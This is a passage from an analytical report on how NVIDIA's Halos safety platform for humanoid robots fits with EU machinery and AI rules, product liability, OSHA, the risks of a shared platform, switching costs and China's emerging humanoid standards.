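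The narrow reading fits the ordinary sense of the words better, but the broad one fits the purpose of the rule, because a network that misses crouching workers is dangerous even if it has stopped learning. Cristal Standards has no official standing, and a court or the European Commission could adopt either reading. A firm that plans to sell in Europe should ask an assessor before it finishes its design. While the question remains open, outside certification is the safer choice because it satisfies the rule under either reading.

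NVIDIA's choice of products affects who bears this burden. If NVIDIA sold a finished, trained person detector as a safety component, NVIDIA itself might have to submit it for assessment. For Digit 5, any such duty would fall on Agility, because the detector is Agility's own.

### The overlap with the AI Act

Until July 2026, AI safety components in machinery were also due to come under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and removed machinery from the group of products to which those rules apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

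In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes and leaves no record of why. They argue that the change leaves safeguards against such failures unresolved for two years.

The delay is shorter than that, because the AI Act's requirements for AI in products were not yet in force. They were due in August 2027, and the same omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for other products as well. If the Commission meets its deadline, the requirements will therefore reach machinery a year later than originally planned, at the same time as lifts and toys. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation has its own rules on software and autonomous behaviour.

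Ståhl and Romani make a stronger case about the content, which nobody has seen. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers may rely on those written for the AI Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the requested standards had appeared. It covers quality management, so a humanoid maker cannot use it as a standard for the accuracy of its person detector.

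Article 25 of the AI Act requires many firms that supply parts for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. The omnibus requires the Commission to carry over into the machinery rules the technical requirements for high-risk systems and four articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but not Article 25. Unless the Commission adds something similar, a robot maker's access to a supplier's safety information will continue to depend on its contract with the supplier.

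The European version of ISO 25785-1 could eventually give makers a simpler way to comply with the law. ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026), from the Serbian standards institute, links the project to the Machinery Regulation. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, a robot that meets it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Firms would then have a strong reason to follow the committee's text rather than any supplier's.

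### Who pays after an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished machine. If a flaw in Halos Core froze a humanoid's safety function and the robot crushed someone's hand, the victim could in principle sue both NVIDIA and the robot maker.

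NVIDIA could not rely on its terms of use to avoid such a claim, because the directive bars contracts from limiting liability to the injured person. The warning in a copy of the first GR00T model card, which put "sole responsibility" on the user, would not bind a warehouse worker who had never seen it. NVIDIA would have a better defence if the defect lay in how the robot maker had designed the robot around NVIDIA's part. This will often be the case, since the maker chooses the safe state and programs how the robot stops. Liability for GR00T itself is harder to judge. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a court might not accept that description of a model NVIDIA gives away to firms that buy its computers.

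American workplace safety law applies primarily to employers. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A separate rule requires them to guard dangerous machine parts. If a humanoid injures someone in a warehouse, OSHA would normally cite the warehouse operator, while the robot's maker and NVIDIA would face lawsuits under state product liability law.

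Common industry practice can acquire legal force through regulators and the courts. OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard was recognised, and a jury can consider what other makers do when it decides whether a design was reasonable. If NVIDIA's platform led nearly every humanoid maker to slow its robots near people, a maker whose robot didn't slow down would have a hard time defending the design in court, even if NVIDIA had never voted on a standards committee.

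### Sharing the cost and sharing the flaw

The economic case for a common platform is strong because analysing a chip with billions of transistors costs about the same whether one robot maker uses the result or a hundred do. 钛媒体 says certification usually takes four to five years and 15 to 25% of a project's budget, and expects Halos to shorten it to about two years. It gives no source for these figures, so they reflect the industry's hopes more than Halos's results. But even a much smaller saving could lead a young firm to attempt certification when it otherwise wouldn't.

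A common platform also gives firms a common vocabulary. If every maker means the same thing by "safe state" and "muting", a warehouse manager can compare two robots, and an engineer who changes jobs does not have to relearn the terms. NVIDIA has weakened this benefit by using "certified" and "open source" loosely in its publicity.

The drawback of a shared platform is that one mistake can be in every robot. If ten makers with 10,000 robots each built their own safety computers, each design might have a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. A shared platform, with far more engineering behind it, might reduce that chance to 2%, but the flaw could then be in all 100,000 robots.

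| | Ten separate designs | One shared platform |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of robots with a serious flaw | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that all 100,000 have one | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50 |

These percentages are invented, and they assume that the separate designs fail independently. The shared platform is five times better on average but makes an industry-wide fault a realistic possibility. If someone found such a fault, operators might have to switch off every robot until NVIDIA had a fix and each maker had tested it. An attacker would also need only one weakness to reach all ten fleets.

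Makers can keep most of the benefit and avoid much of this danger by adding independent safety hardware. A humanoid with person detection on IGX Thor could also carry a laser scanner and a small safety controller from another supplier, which could slow the arms on its own. Digit 5 also has an independent safety controller. The extra parts add cost and weight, however, and NVIDIA promotes IGX Thor partly by saying that one computer can do both jobs.

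### The cost of leaving

钛媒体 compares Halos with CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its graphics processors. NVIDIA gave CUDA away, universities taught it, and AI developers built on it until switching to another chip cost more than the chip itself. 钛媒体 argues that Halos adds a "compliance lock" to these switching costs. A firm that changes its computer halfway through certification may have to discard the evidence it has already collected.

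The argument is sound in principle, and simple arithmetic shows when it would bite. If a rival computer saved $1,000 per robot but repeating the safety work cost $2 million:

$2,000,000 ÷ $1,000 = 2,000 robots

A firm would have to sell 2,000 humanoids before the switch paid off, and Agility plans to deploy only about 800 in 2027. Any certified component creates some switching cost, even one from a small supplier. The cost would be higher with NVIDIA if the safety evidence showed compliance with NVIDIA's own IGX requirements, which have little relevance to another chip. Evidence that starts from the robot's hazards and from IEC 61508 would be easier to reuse.

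NVIDIA has also done work that could make it easier for robot makers to switch suppliers. IEEE (2021) describes P2851, a project to create a common format for exchanging safety analyses between companies. Mariani chaired it, another NVIDIA employee was secretary, and the vice-chair came from Qualcomm, a direct competitor. At that time 34 companies belonged to it. A robot maker with its failure analysis in a shared format could reuse more of it with a new supplier. If NVIDIA let customers export their IGX evidence in such a format, the charge of a compliance lock would be much weaker.

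A higher minimum level of safety benefits only those who can meet it. A published standard and IGX both cost money, but anyone can buy the standard without NVIDIA's approval and apply it to any chip.

### Rival suppliers and China's own rules

NVIDIA has competitors for every part of the platform. Qualcomm sells industrial processors with a safety island. Texas Instruments, a Halos partner, also makes processors with safety features that a robot maker can use without NVIDIA. The German firms Pilz and SICK have sold safety controllers and scanners to factories for decades, and a maker can use them alongside any AI computer. These products are less convenient for a firm that already runs GR00T on Jetson, but because they exist, a certifier would have no technical reason to insist on Halos.

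NVIDIA also lists two rivals as existing members of its inspection lab: Boston Dynamics and Synapticon, which makes motor drives with built-in safety functions. We cannot tell from their membership which computer or safety controller either company's customers will use.

China is the largest obstacle to NVIDIA setting safety practice worldwide. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports an official count of more than 400 Chinese humanoid models, over half the world total. If practice means what most firms do, NVIDIA probably can't establish it without Chinese makers. They can buy NVIDIA's parts, and NVIDIA says China recognises the body that accredited its lab. But they can also buy robot computers from domestic suppliers such as D-Robotics, which grew out of the car-chip firm Horizon Robotics.

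The Chinese government intends to set standards for humanoids itself rather than leave them to suppliers. Its industry ministry proposed in August 2026 to develop at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies promoting and applying them. Xinhua reported on 2 December that the ministry was also seeking comments on plans for mandatory standards, including ones for the electrical and mechanical safety of humanoids. Another, on ethical design, would require each robot to carry a unique, unalterable code and to keep reminding people that it is a robot. The comment period runs from 3 to 9 December.

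These are proposals to write standards, so their technical content may be a long way off. *Standards and Regulations*, from the trade site Robot Today, is therefore premature in calling China the only jurisdiction with a complete national standard for humanoids. It also says that North American practice certifies the workspace in which a robot operates, while the Chinese framework certifies the robot's intelligence, so the routes to certification are separate. A maker selling in both markets would need two sets of evidence, and an inspection against NVIDIA's IGX requirements might count towards only one of them.
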